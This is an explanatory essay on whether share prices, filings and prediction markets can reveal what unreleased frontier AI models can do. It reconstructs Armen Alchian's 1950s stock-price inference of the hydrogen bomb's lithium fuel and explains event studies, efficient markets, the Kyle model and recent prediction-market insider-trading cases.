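# Inferring hidden frontier AI capability from financial markets and investor disclosures

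## What AI companies keep hidden and what investors get to see

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and these companies often have a model stronger than any they have released. Hidden capability is what their unreleased or restricted models can do beyond what the public has seen. Rivals and governments want to know how much hidden capability exists, but the developers have commercial and security reasons not to disclose it.

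Building these models also takes enormous sums of other people's money, and raising and spending it leaves a financial record. Share prices move, executives announce spending plans, and a company that wants to sell stock to the public has to publish a prospectus. Some outsiders therefore try to infer what a hidden model can do from this record. In the 1950s the economist Armen Alchian used stock prices in a similar way to work out the fuel of the hydrogen bomb. How well this can work for AI depends a good deal on what the companies are hiding and what each one has to tell investors.

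### Why the best model is rarely the public one

The most obvious cause of the gap is testing. After training a model, a developer spends weeks or months checking what it can do and whether it is safe to sell, and some of its staff can use the model throughout. Anthropic launched its current models on November 9, 2026, and ordinary customers could not use them before then. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models had already solved two open problems in the physics of black holes by launch, and had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (turned it into a form that a computer can check) in 30 hours.

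Restricted access keeps some capability from the public even after a model launches. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. When the pair first appeared in June, the safeguards sent questions on some topics to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The public therefore lacks some abilities, mostly in hacking and biology, rather than a whole better model. An earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, was a bigger secret until a leak revealed its existence.

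AI companies can also use a new model internally, to write code and run experiments for its successor, long before they sell it. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future ones, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). This suggests that the normal practice is to start sooner. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, in a passage Lifland quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He also described pausing some launches. A paused launch is worse for outsiders, because the company can keep using the model while nobody else can try it.

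On December 4, 2026, OpenAI posted six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the ordinary sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) that the result came from an internal model. Outsiders now know that OpenAI has an internal system that can settle a major open problem in topology, but they know it because OpenAI chose to publish the result and chose when to do so.

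In *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that working inside a frontier company is about as informative as having a crystal ball that sees 2.5 months ahead. The past delays they cite were longer. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage, in which a model learns from text) about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Buck and Anders think competition has shortened these delays since then.

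The 2.5-month figure should be treated with some caution because it covers everything useful for making AI go well, including safety methods, and describes a well-connected researcher who hears the gossip. A fund manager is presumably further behind. The same delay also hides more when progress is faster, and Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer. Buck and Anders expect the gap itself to grow if one company gets well ahead of the others, since a developer that feels safely ahead has less reason to release anything.

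### Capability, inputs, revenue and belief

Most of what appears in a financial record concerns inputs, revenue or belief rather than capability. Capability is what a model can do. Inputs are the computing power (or "compute"), staff and data that go into making it. Revenue is what customers pay to use it. Belief is what investors expect a company's models to do, and to earn, in the future. These are easy to confuse because they have tended to rise together over several years, but they can diverge over a few months or a single afternoon.

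For example, by early autumn 2022 OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-4, but ChatGPT did not exist yet and customers were still paying for older models. OpenAI's capability had jumped, but an ordinary investor could not have looked up anything that showed a similar jump.

Inputs such as spending can also rise without a rise in capability. SpaceX now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In August 2026, SpaceX's shares fell 8% as $18 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, such as data centres) overshadowed good earnings, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). The investors who sold evidently did not see the spending as good news. SpaceX also builds rockets, so some of the money may have had nothing to do with AI. Even money spent on AI chips does not improve Grok until someone has installed the chips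 and trained a model on them.

SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes this partly to computing leases and the purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Renting out computers and buying a business that already has customers both raise revenue without making Grok any better. Gerut also names Grok as a cause, so a better or more popular model may account for some of the rise. A payment can also be an input for one company and revenue for another, as when Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing.

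Investors' beliefs about Anthropic shifted on its first day as a listed company without any change in its models' capability. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18. The next morning they opened at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, but by 2:20 p.m. they had fallen to about $95, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The opening jump is weak evidence that investors changed their minds, because banks commonly price new shares below what the market will pay. The later fall, which erased roughly $350 billion of market value within hours, is harder to explain away.

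### Who reports what to whom

A listed company in the United States files a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) and an annual report (Form 10-K), plus a short notice (Form 8-K) when certain important events happen in between. Executives usually also give guidance, which is a forecast of revenue or spending, when they present results to analysts. These disclosures are regular and detailed, and nearly all of them are about money. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to September 30 contains the standard balance sheets, cash flows, notes to the accounts and management's discussion of the results, and the form has no item for what the company's best unreleased model can do.

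A company preparing to list files an S-1, the registration statement that contains its prospectus. It may first submit a confidential draft for review by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic did this on June 1, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). The public version came out nearly five months later, on October 26, and *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) called it the most detailed public look yet at the business. Axios had expected OpenAI's S-1 to be public by the time Anthropic set its price, but it was not, so investors could not compare the two.

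Private companies owe the public very little. They show investors a slide deck in confidence and announce a funding round when it suits them, and much of the rest gets out through reporters. OpenAI's plans for a listing reached the public in just this piecemeal way:

- In June 2026 the company, then valued at $852 billion, said that it had filed in confidence, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.
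- In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).
- In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026 in a podcast interview and gave safety as the reason, as Garfinkle recounts in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026).

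None of these came with a set of accounts.

Suppliers' disclosures can reveal some of what AI companies spend. SpaceX's filing for its own public offering showed that Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month for computing, when Anthropic was still private and published no accounts. Fried notes that Anthropic's S-1 has since raised this figure to as much as $3.1 billion. But Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reports how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers and usually doesn't name them.

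AI companies share some information about unreleased models with outsiders other than investors. California's SB-53 requires them to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models in internal use (Buck and Anders). Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the same access as an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company publishes long risk reports, but Amodei has conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

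In December 2026 the main developers stand as follows.

| Developer | Status | What investors can read |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which trades on Nasdaq | Alphabet's reports, which also cover search, advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Trade on Nasdaq | Quarterly and annual reports, mostly about other businesses |
| SpaceX (xAI, Grok) | On Nasdaq since June 2026, as SPCX | Quarterly reports that also cover rockets and satellites |
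| Anthropic | On Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, as ANT | The S-1; its first annual report should follow in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Private, with a confidential filing and no listing in 2026 | Funding announcements, press reports, the accounts of its partners |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Trades in New York and Hong Kong | Company reports, mostly about online shopping and cloud computing |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | In Hong Kong since January 2026 | Half-yearly and annual reports |

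The rows overlap more than the table suggests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers and competitors, as Fried points out, so buying Alphabet shares also means buying a small stake in Anthropic. Among the leading American developers, only Anthropic has publicly traded shares and a business built almost entirely on its own models. As of December 5, 2026, its shares had sixteen days of price history.

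### Could a share price contain a secret?

Eugene Fama's review *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) set out the three forms that economists now use for the claim that prices reflect information. The forms differ in which information they cover.

- **Weak form:** prices reflect everything in the record of past prices, so nobody can expect to beat the market by studying charts.
- **Semi-strong form:** prices reflect all public information. Once Anthropic has published its S-1, the price adjusts quickly, and reading the document a week later gives no advantage.
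- **Strong form:** prices reflect all information, including what only insiders know.

Suppose a listed developer finishes training a model in October. Fifty employees know that it is far better than anyone expected, no trace of this is public, and the company announces the model in January. If markets are efficient in the semi-strong sense, the price does not react in October and jumps in January, when the news becomes public. The weak form assumes even less, so it does not imply an October rise either. Only the strong form implies that the price rose in October and therefore already reflected the secret.

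Hardly anyone believes the strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis literally. Fama didn't, and cited evidence that corporate insiders and the specialists who ran trading on the New York Stock Exchange had information that prices did not yet reflect. A secret can affect prices only if someone who knows it trades on it, or if other people guess it from how insiders behave. US law generally prohibits employees from trading on important information that their company has not made public.

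Even without insider trading, a price can come close to reflecting a secret. Investors can combine public clues, such as a large computing contract or six unexpected mathematics papers, and push the price towards the truth, which is consistent with the semi-strong form. The price then reflects an educated guess, which may be wrong. Even the strong form covers only what somebody already knows, and Buck and Anders recall that the success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it.

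## How Armen Alchian identified the hydrogen bomb's fuel from stock prices

Armen Alchian taught economics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and consulted for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did classified work for the Air Force. In the early 1950s RAND's physicists and engineers would not tell him which metal the United States was putting into its new hydrogen bomb, so he looked at share prices and correctly concluded that it was lithium. He wrote a paper about the finding, which RAND made him withdraw.

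No copy of Alchian's paper survives, and his recollection of it decades later does not fit the price records very well. But the method is simple enough to reconstruct, and two economists have since used newspapers from 1953 and 1954 to test whether it would have worked.

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb as a trigger, which compresses and heats a second fuel until light atoms in it fuse. In the first American test, on November 1, 1952, that second fuel was liquid deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Deuterium has to be kept hundreds of degrees below zero to stay liquid, which makes it impractical for a weapon. Lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium, is solid at room temperature. The United States first tried it in a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, on March 1, 1954 (still February 28 in Washington). The explosion was equal to 15 million tons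 of TNT, two and a half times what the designers expected.

### From a yearbook to a memorandum

Alchian told the story in a 1996 essay and a 2000 interview. Newhard (2014) quotes both in *The stock market speaks* and reconstructs the study.

Alchian started with a list of candidate fuels. The essay mentions lithium, beryllium, thorium "or some other", and the interview adds thallium. He asked his RAND colleague Herman Kahn which one the bomb used, and Kahn said he couldn't tell him.

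He then went to the RAND library and looked up each metal in a Department of Commerce yearbook to see which companies produced it. By his account, this took about ten minutes. Newhard repeated the search with the government's *Minerals Yearbook* for 1954. That volume wasn't published until 1958, so Alchian must have used an earlier one, and his list of companies may have been a little different.

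Alchian then dropped companies whose share price would not respond, which left four or five firms, but his accounts don't explain how he did this. Newhard excluded Westinghouse, which produced thorium, along with Monsanto and DuPont, because they were so large and varied that one metal could hardly affect their value. Three listed companies produced lithium. American Potash & Chemical made too many other chemicals, and Foote Mineral made only one lithium product, so Newhard followed Alchian in using the Lithium Corporation of America. The others in the comparison were Beryllium Corporation for beryllium, Metal Hydrides for thorium, and American Smelting and Refining for thallium.

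Finally, Alchian called the brokerage Dean Witter for the companies' share prices. Only one stock had risen. He wrote this up in a memorandum titled "The Stock Market Speaks" and passed it around RAND. In the interview he recalled the head of RAND phoning to say "we've got to suppress this". Daniel Benjamin, who edited Alchian's collected papers, writes in the introduction to *Choice and cost under uncertainty* (2006) that the manuscript and all the copies were confiscated and, as far as anyone can determine, destroyed.

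The paper's suppression is some evidence that Alchian had identified the right metal, but it isn't conclusive, because a security officer might well have pulled any paper that speculated about the bomb's contents.

If the secret metal had been thallium, Alchian would probably have missed it. Its only listed producer, American Smelting, was a large company in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, so the government's orders would probably have been too small to show in its share price.

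A bigger gap in Alchian's list of candidate fuels was deuterium. According to the history that Newhard quotes, the designers of the 1952 bomb considered lithium deuteride, deuterated ammonia and liquid deuterium, and chose liquid deuterium. Deuterium comes from water, and William Laurence's *The hell bomb* (1951) pointed out that the government already had plants to extract it. If the designers had stayed with liquid deuterium, the bomb would not have affected any of the stocks Alchian compared, and he might still have picked whichever one happened to go up.

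### The arithmetic of an event study

Economists call this kind of exercise an event study, which compares a security's return around an event with the return expected without it. Alchian liked to say he had done the first one, and Newhard agrees, but the textbook chapter *Event Studies* credits a 1933 study by Dolley. The version researchers now copy comes from a 1969 paper on stock splits by Eugene Fama and three colleagues.

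As far as anyone knows, Alchian just looked at the prices. A formal event study adds an estimate of how the stock would have behaved anyway. Ethan Struby, an economist at Carleton College, wrote up the lithium case as a classroom exercise, and Struby, in *Explosive returns*, sets out the calculation. With weekly data it needs four quantities:

- **Expected return** = α + β × the market's return that week. The analyst estimates α (the stock's own drift) and β (how strongly it moves with the market) from an earlier, uneventful period, the estimation window.
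- **Abnormal return** = actual return − expected return.
- **Cumulative abnormal return** = the sum of the abnormal returns over the weeks of interest, the event window.
- **t-statistic** = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (σ × √L), where σ is the typical size of the weekly abnormal return in the estimation window and L is the number of weeks in the event window.

The square root is there because random weekly errors partly cancel, so the noise in the total grows more slowly than the number of weeks. By convention, a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 counts as significant, since chance alone would produce one that far from zero only about one time in twenty.

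Struby's estimates and Newhard's prices are enough for a worked example. Between January and July 1953, Lithium Corporation had an α of −0.48% a week, a β of 1.16 against the Dow, and a σ of 4.41%. The event window is the eight weeks before Castle Bravo, when the shares rose from $5.125 to $8.875 and the Dow from 280.90 to 294.54. In logarithmic returns, which can be added from week to week, those gains are 54.9% and 4.7%.

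The expected return is 8 × (−0.48%) + 1.16 × 4.7%, or about 1.6%. That leaves a cumulative abnormal return of about 53%. The noise is 4.41% × √8, or about 12.5%, so the t-statistic is a little over 4. The rise is very unlikely to be ordinary price variation.

However, the calculation does not show why the shares rose. It also depends on the model of expected returns being right, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. A large abnormal return can mean that something happened to the company or that the estimate of normal returns was poor.

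### What the shares did in 1954

Newhard collected closing bids from the *Wall Street Journal* for all four companies. The stocks performed as follows.

| Stock or index | Metal | Dec. 31, 1953 | Feb. 26, 1954 | Change in March | Change in 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation | Lithium | $5.125 | $8.875 | +28% | +461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | $24.75 | $27.25 | −5% | +64% |
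| American Smelting | Thallium | $28.00 | $28.625 | +15% | +61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | $14.50 | $12.75 | +20% | +62% |
| Dow Jones index | None | 280.90 | 294.54 | +3% | +43% |

(Newhard puts the Dow's rise in March at 2.3%, but the index levels in the same paper work out at 3.0%.)

By February 26, the last trading day before the test, Lithium Corporation's shares had gained 73% since New Year, while none of the others had gained more than about 10%. The shares changed little in the first few days after the test, dipping to $8.75 on March 3, but they reached $10 on March 8 and $11 by March 12. Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting that the government had set off an "atomic device" and that a hydrogen bomb test was still to come.

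On March 14 the *New York Times* reported that the hydrogen bomb had already gone off. The shares rose from $10.75 the next day to $13.125 on March 23, 48% above their last price before the test, and ended the month at $11.375. By December 30 they had reached $28.75.

Newhard thinks the share price gradually came to reflect private knowledge of the test. Insiders may have bought shares before the explosion, and word of its success spread slowly afterwards because so much about it was classified. This is possible, but there was also ordinary business news about lithium in March. On March 10 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Lithium Corporation was carrying out a $7 million expansion. Its president attributed the expansion to growth of about 1,000% since 1946 in the use of lithium for ceramics, grease, air conditioning and other civilian purposes. Newhard lists the article in an appendix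 but omits it from the day-by-day account of the share price, which includes only news about bombs.

The *Journal* had also printed the supposed secret more than a month before the test. On January 28 it described lithium as "the key in making a new top-secret hydrogen bomb" and named the three companies that produced it, including Lithium Corporation. Anyone who bought the shares in February or March could have been acting on that report.

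### What Alchian could have seen

A more basic problem with using the March figures to test Alchian's story is that he remembered finishing before the explosion. According to the essay, he followed the prices through the second half of 1953 and circulated the memorandum in January. According to the interview, the decisive rise came in about September and he noticed it around October. Newhard's replication shows that someone who tried the method in the spring of 1954 would have picked lithium, but not that Alchian had good evidence when he picked it.

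The shares rose much less between August and December than Alchian recalled. He remembered them going from "about $2 or $3" to about $13, but their low for the year was $3.50, in mid-September. Newhard's monthly returns imply prices of about $4.38 at the end of October and $5.88 at the end of November, and the shares slipped to $5.125 by New Year's Eve. They didn't reach $13 until three weeks after the test. Alchian also remembered the price settling down after the bomb went off, but it more than doubled between late March and the end of that year.

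Alchian was in his eighties when he told the story, so he may have merged his memories of autumn 1953 and the following spring. He may also have written the memorandum later than he thought, although both accounts clearly place it before the test. The version most favourable to him may be that he wrote it near the end of January. The shares rose almost 49% that month, to about $7.60, so by then he could have seen them double from their September low. He would then have written it within days of the *Journal* article that named lithium.

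Struby tests the period that Alchian described, using January to July 1953 as the estimation window and August to December as the event window. In the simplest model, which uses the stock's average return as its expected return, Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return becomes significant in mid-November and stays so until mid-December, apart from a dip around the end of November. Struby concludes that Alchian's "eyeball econometrics" were correct.

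The result is fragile, as Struby also shows:

- If the estimation window ends in June instead of July, the weekly result is significant only at the 10% level, and no longer at the usual 5%.
- If the expected return takes account of the Dow, only one week remains significant. Daily data hold up better, with significant returns for much of late November and early December.
- If the estimation window also includes April to December 1954, almost nothing is significant until the end of March 1954.

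The last of these is the least damaging. Lithium Corporation's shares rose by an average of 2.75% a week between April and December 1954. Counting those months as normal raises the estimate of the stock's usual return, so the modest gains of 1953 no longer look unusual. If the boom resulted from the hydrogen bomb, those months don't belong in a measure of normal returns. In any case, Alchian could not have used these prices, because they came after his analysis.

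The evidence from 1953 alone may overstate the abnormal gain because it relies on an α of −0.48% a week. In a flat market, that α implies a fall of about 8% over the 17 weeks from the start of August to late November, so an unchanged price would count as an 8% abnormal gain. The standard error of α is 0.75%, so the true drift could easily have been zero.

Struby also follows the common practice of ignoring errors in the estimated expected return. That is harmless with a long estimation window, but Struby's is only 30 weeks long. Allowing for such errors in the simplest model would increase the noise over 17 weeks by about 25%, enough to lower a t-statistic of 2.3 to 1.8.

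Checking prices repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. A price that moves at random, checked weekly for 22 weeks, will cross the usual significance threshold at least once about a quarter of the time. Struby checked four stocks, as Alchian presumably did, so it would not have been very surprising for one to stand out by chance.

Struby responds to such doubts that a weak test result does not prove that nothing happened, and that the rise was large enough to matter economically whatever its t-statistic. That seems fair, since Lithium Corporation beat the other three stocks and the Dow in every month from November 1953 to the test except December. Still, the pattern is much easier to see as a clue when one already knows that the answer is lithium. If another RAND economist had tried the same thing and settled on beryllium, probably nobody would have told the story.

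On balance, stock prices in late 1953 gave Alchian a reason to favour lithium over the other metals on his list, but he would have needed other information to be confident.

### A secret or an order book?

Plenty of other public information also pointed to lithium. In early 1950, Time's *A Touch of Sun* said that lithium would probably be an ingredient of the hydrogen bomb, and that lithium hydride would be a handy way to pack it. Laurence's 1951 book named lithium as the raw material for tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that would help ignite the bomb. The September 1952 issue of *Popular Science*, which Newhard quotes, called lithium "the H Bomb metal", mainly because of tritium, and added as pure speculation that the bombs might contain lithium itself.

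Alchian never mentioned having read any of this, but anyone who had would already have considered lithium the most likely of the four metals. A moderate rise in one lithium company's shares would then have been enough to confirm it.

These articles also show the limits of what Alchian could learn from the share price. A government that wanted lithium only to make tritium would have bought it from the same companies as one that wanted it for the main fuel. Alchian could therefore hope to learn which metal mattered, but not what it did inside the bomb or whether the design would work, which the designers themselves did not know until they tried it.

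The government was going to need a lot of lithium, because the useful isotope, lithium-6, makes up less than a tenth of the natural metal. According to a history published by Y-12, the Energy Department's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the first process for separating lithium-6 was going into production in August 1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb containing lithium deuteride that same month. Officials from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, then came to Oak Ridge to ask how to speed up the work. The declassified report *Thermonuclear Weapon Capability* describes weapon production as mainly dependent on lithium-6 from Oak Ridge.

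Large orders of lithium for the bomb program would soon have raised a supplier's profits. On November 30, 1953, the *Wall Street Journal* published Lithium Corporation's results for the first nine months of the year. Net income had risen from $16,446 to $113,071, and earnings per share from 3 cents to 26 cents. (Struby describes this as an eightfold rise in revenue per share, but the figures Newhard gives are for profit.) Such earnings growth could explain the autumn rise in the share price without any leak about a bomb.

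The timing is a slight difficulty, because the abnormal returns became significant about two weeks before the results came out. Struby suggests that people who knew the results may have traded on them early. The law was much looser then, and Newhard notes that the court decision barring trading on inside information came only in 1966. Investors could also have taken a hint from the news on November 19 that American Potash was adding a new source of lithium ore, that demand was growing steadily, and that lithium products had long been in short supply.

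A trader who acted on any of this needed to know only that lithium was selling well, so a clerk who saw the orders would have been as well placed as a scientist at Los Alamos. The price therefore more likely reflected lithium orders than knowledge of the bomb's design. Alchian connected the price to the bomb by starting from a list of metals that a bomb might need.

That connection could have been wrong. Greases and ceramics took about two thirds of the lithium used in 1954, according to the yearbook that Newhard cites, although there were no official consumption figures. A boom in all-weather grease would also have raised Lithium Corporation's profits, and Alchian would have taken the same rise in its shares as evidence about weapons. Comparing lithium with beryllium and thorium helps rule out general enthusiasm for exotic metals as the cause of the rise, but it can't show which use of lithium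 was responsible.

Some people in the industry were willing to let investors make the connection themselves. In April 1954 a sales executive at Foote Mineral said that the company was in the best position to supply lithium if the government wanted any, and added, "You can draw any conclusion you wish from that." By then Time's *The Making of the H-Bomb* had reported that most outside guessers thought the bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium-6 and deuterium. American officials were refusing to say what was in the fallout from Castle Bravo because they feared that the Soviet Union would learn about the fuel, which it had in fact already tested.

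### What made the inference possible

Only a few metals were plausible, a standard reference book named the companies that produced them, and Alchian could check them all in an afternoon. He also needed to know only which metal it was. For a question such as how powerful the bomb would be, he would have had no such list of companies to check.

Lithium Corporation was a small company that made little besides lithium. At the end of 1953 it had 547,750 shares priced at $5.125 each, so the whole company was worth about $2.8 million. Its sales that year were $2.3 million. Any serious government programme would transform a business of that size, whereas American Smelting could have sold the government a great deal of thallium without its shareholders noticing.

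The company most exposed to the secret was small, which made its share price a fairly crude way to detect it. The shares traded over the counter, through dealers who quoted prices to each other, rather than on an exchange. Recorded prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar. At $5 a share, one step is 2.5%, about the size of the stock's typical daily noise in Struby's estimates. Struby thinks thin trading may also have delayed the price's response to earnings news.

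The last requirement was a buyer whose orders showed up in the company's revenue. The Atomic Energy Commission could classify the bomb's design, but it had to buy lithium from companies that reported to shareholders. Lithium Corporation's sales rose to $3.2 million in 1954, doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956, to $12.2 million. Newhard takes this growth as a sign that investors had judged well in 1954.

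Investors had certainly judged the orders well, but it is less clear that they judged the profits well. At $28.75, the shares cost about 70 times the company's 1954 earnings of 40 cents a share. Two years later, sales had almost quadrupled, but the company was earning only 45 cents a share.

By about 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission was buying more than half of all lithium production, according to an investors' manual that Newhard cites. The industry survey *Lithium Raw Materials* reports that when the purchases ended in 1959, several producers had to close, including Maywood Chemical and Quebec Lithium.

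## When a price can reveal a secret

Alchian's reasoning about lithium shares worked only because several things were true at once. The same applies to anyone who hopes to learn about an unreleased AI model from a price. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone who knows the secret, or a piece of it, trades.
2. That trading moves the price.
3. The value of the traded security depends enough on the secret (its exposure).
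4. An outsider can rule out the other reasons for the move.

All four have to hold. If each had an independent 80% chance, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

### Why anyone would trade on a secret

Two results in economic theory complicate the intuition that people who know something valuable will trade on it. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the first, a paradox, in 1980. Research costs money. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could earn that money back by trading, so nobody would do the research, and prices couldn't reflect it. They resolved the paradox by arguing that prices stay slightly wrong, by just enough to pay the people who investigate.

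An employee who sees a new model's test results at work gets the information without any extra work, but risks being fired or imprisoned for trading on it. An outside analyst runs less legal risk but has to spend months working out the same information. If the potential profit doesn't justify the risk or the effort, the information stays out of the price.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem (1982) shows that, under certain conditions, private information alone never leads to a trade. Suppose an employee of an AI company offers a shareholder $100 a share. Under the theorem's conditions, both were content with what they already owned, both started with the same beliefs, and each knows that the other is rational. The only reason the shareholder can see for the offer is that the employee knows the shares are worth more, so the shareholder refuses. An offer of $110 fails for the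 same reason. The price may still rise as people refuse to sell.

Real markets have plenty of trading because people also need cash, want to spread their risks, or overestimate their own judgment. An insider needs such people to trade with.

Prediction markets are sites where people bet on future events, usually by buying a share that pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of about 10%. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was collecting signatures for a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On May 20 a user of Manifold, where people bet play money, opened a market on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month. Bettors who didn't know about the center's statement soon pushed the chance down from 50% to 10%. Then people who had seen the statement,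 or heard about it from those who had, began to buy.

The Center asked the market's creator to delete it. The creator sold their entire position and unlisted the market, which made people more curious. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying at a low price. Others flooded the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the high price was a joke too. One of the site's top forecasters was 95% sure somebody had inside information. On May 29, the day before the statement came out, this forecaster still put the chance of publication in May at only 55%, and lost a good deal of play money.

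Similar things seem to happen with real money on Polymarket, where people bet through pseudonymous accounts called wallets. In December 2025, four accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that thirteen new wallets had bet more than $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, but it hasn't revealed which bets the employee made (Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting WIRED).

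In the largest case, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential data to bet on the company's annual list of top searches. They allege that the engineer risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The engineer moved to dismiss the charges in September (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI models, but Dubach reports in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 betting on when Google would launch Gemini 3.0.

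Google told reporters that the engineer had used a tool available to all employees. Yet when the engineer bet on the singer who topped the list, the market price implied a near-zero chance of that outcome, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). So thousands of people could apparently have looked up the answer, and almost none had bet on it. Some insiders will trade on what they know, even for play money, but a secret may have no insider willing to do so.

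The AI bets were also about launch dates and similar events. None was about how capable a model was, partly because a betting site needs a question that somebody can settle soon and in public. People usually can't settle how good a model is until it is no longer hidden.

Outsiders also have trouble telling insiders from lucky gamblers. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) classed 556 of 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had placed long-shot bets (4.5%) as potential insiders.

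### How far an insider's trade moves the price

The standard account of how trading moves a price is a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Other people buy and sell at random, for reasons that have nothing to do with its value. A dealer sees only the combined order, can't tell who placed which part of it, and sets the price at the best estimate of the share's value given that total. In the one-period version they all trade once, and then the truth comes out. Kyle's solution is:

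- **Price** = p₀ + λ × net order flow, where p₀ is the price before trading.
- **λ** = σᵥ ÷ (2σᵤ), where σᵥ is the uncertainty about the share's value and σᵤ is the typical size of the random orders.
- **Insider's order** = (v − p₀) ÷ (2λ), where v is the true value.

Multiplying the insider's order by λ gives (v − p₀) ÷ 2, so on average the price moves halfway to the true value. The insider doesn't buy more because that would raise the price of every share in the order.

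In an invented example, a share costs $100, the uncertainty about its value is $10, and random orders typically come to 10,000 shares. The insider knows the share is worth $120. λ is then $0.0005 per share, so the insider buys 20,000 shares, the price rises to $110 on average, and the insider makes $200,000. The random orders typically push the price up or down by another $5. If the secret were worth only $10 a share, the insider would move the price by $5, no more than the random orders typically do.

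If trading is thin and random orders come to only 100 shares, the dealer moves the price a hundred times as much for each share ordered, and the insider buys 200 shares instead of 20,000. The price still rises to $110, but the insider's profit drops to $2,000, and few people would risk prison for that. In a very thin market the insider may therefore not trade at all, and then the price reveals nothing.

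Prices also reveal less of a brief secret than a long one. With many rounds of trading, Kyle's insider spreads the purchases out, and the price gets close to the true value by the time of the announcement. With a single chance to trade, the price moves only halfway to the true value on average. Competition among insiders reveals more. If N insiders know the same thing and each trades once independently, the price moves N ÷ (N + 1) of the way, or two thirds for two insiders. The Manifold insiders' agreement not to buy above 55% therefore makes sense, since it let them act more like one person.

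In the model, the insider can also afford an order of any size. An employee with $100,000 could greatly change the odds on a small prediction market, but would not visibly move Alphabet's share price, because billions of dollars of its shares trade each day.

The Teapot Dome scandal shows how a price can reveal a secret when the insiders are rich and insider trading is legal. In early 1922 Harry Sinclair's oil company secretly obtained a lease on a naval oil reserve by bribing the Secretary of the Interior. Fohlin and Teodorescu (2019), in *The Value of Cronyism*, found that the company's shares rose 48% between mid-February and April 13, the day before newspapers reported the lease. Over the same period, the Dow rose 14% and the shares of a group of rival oil companies rose 13%.

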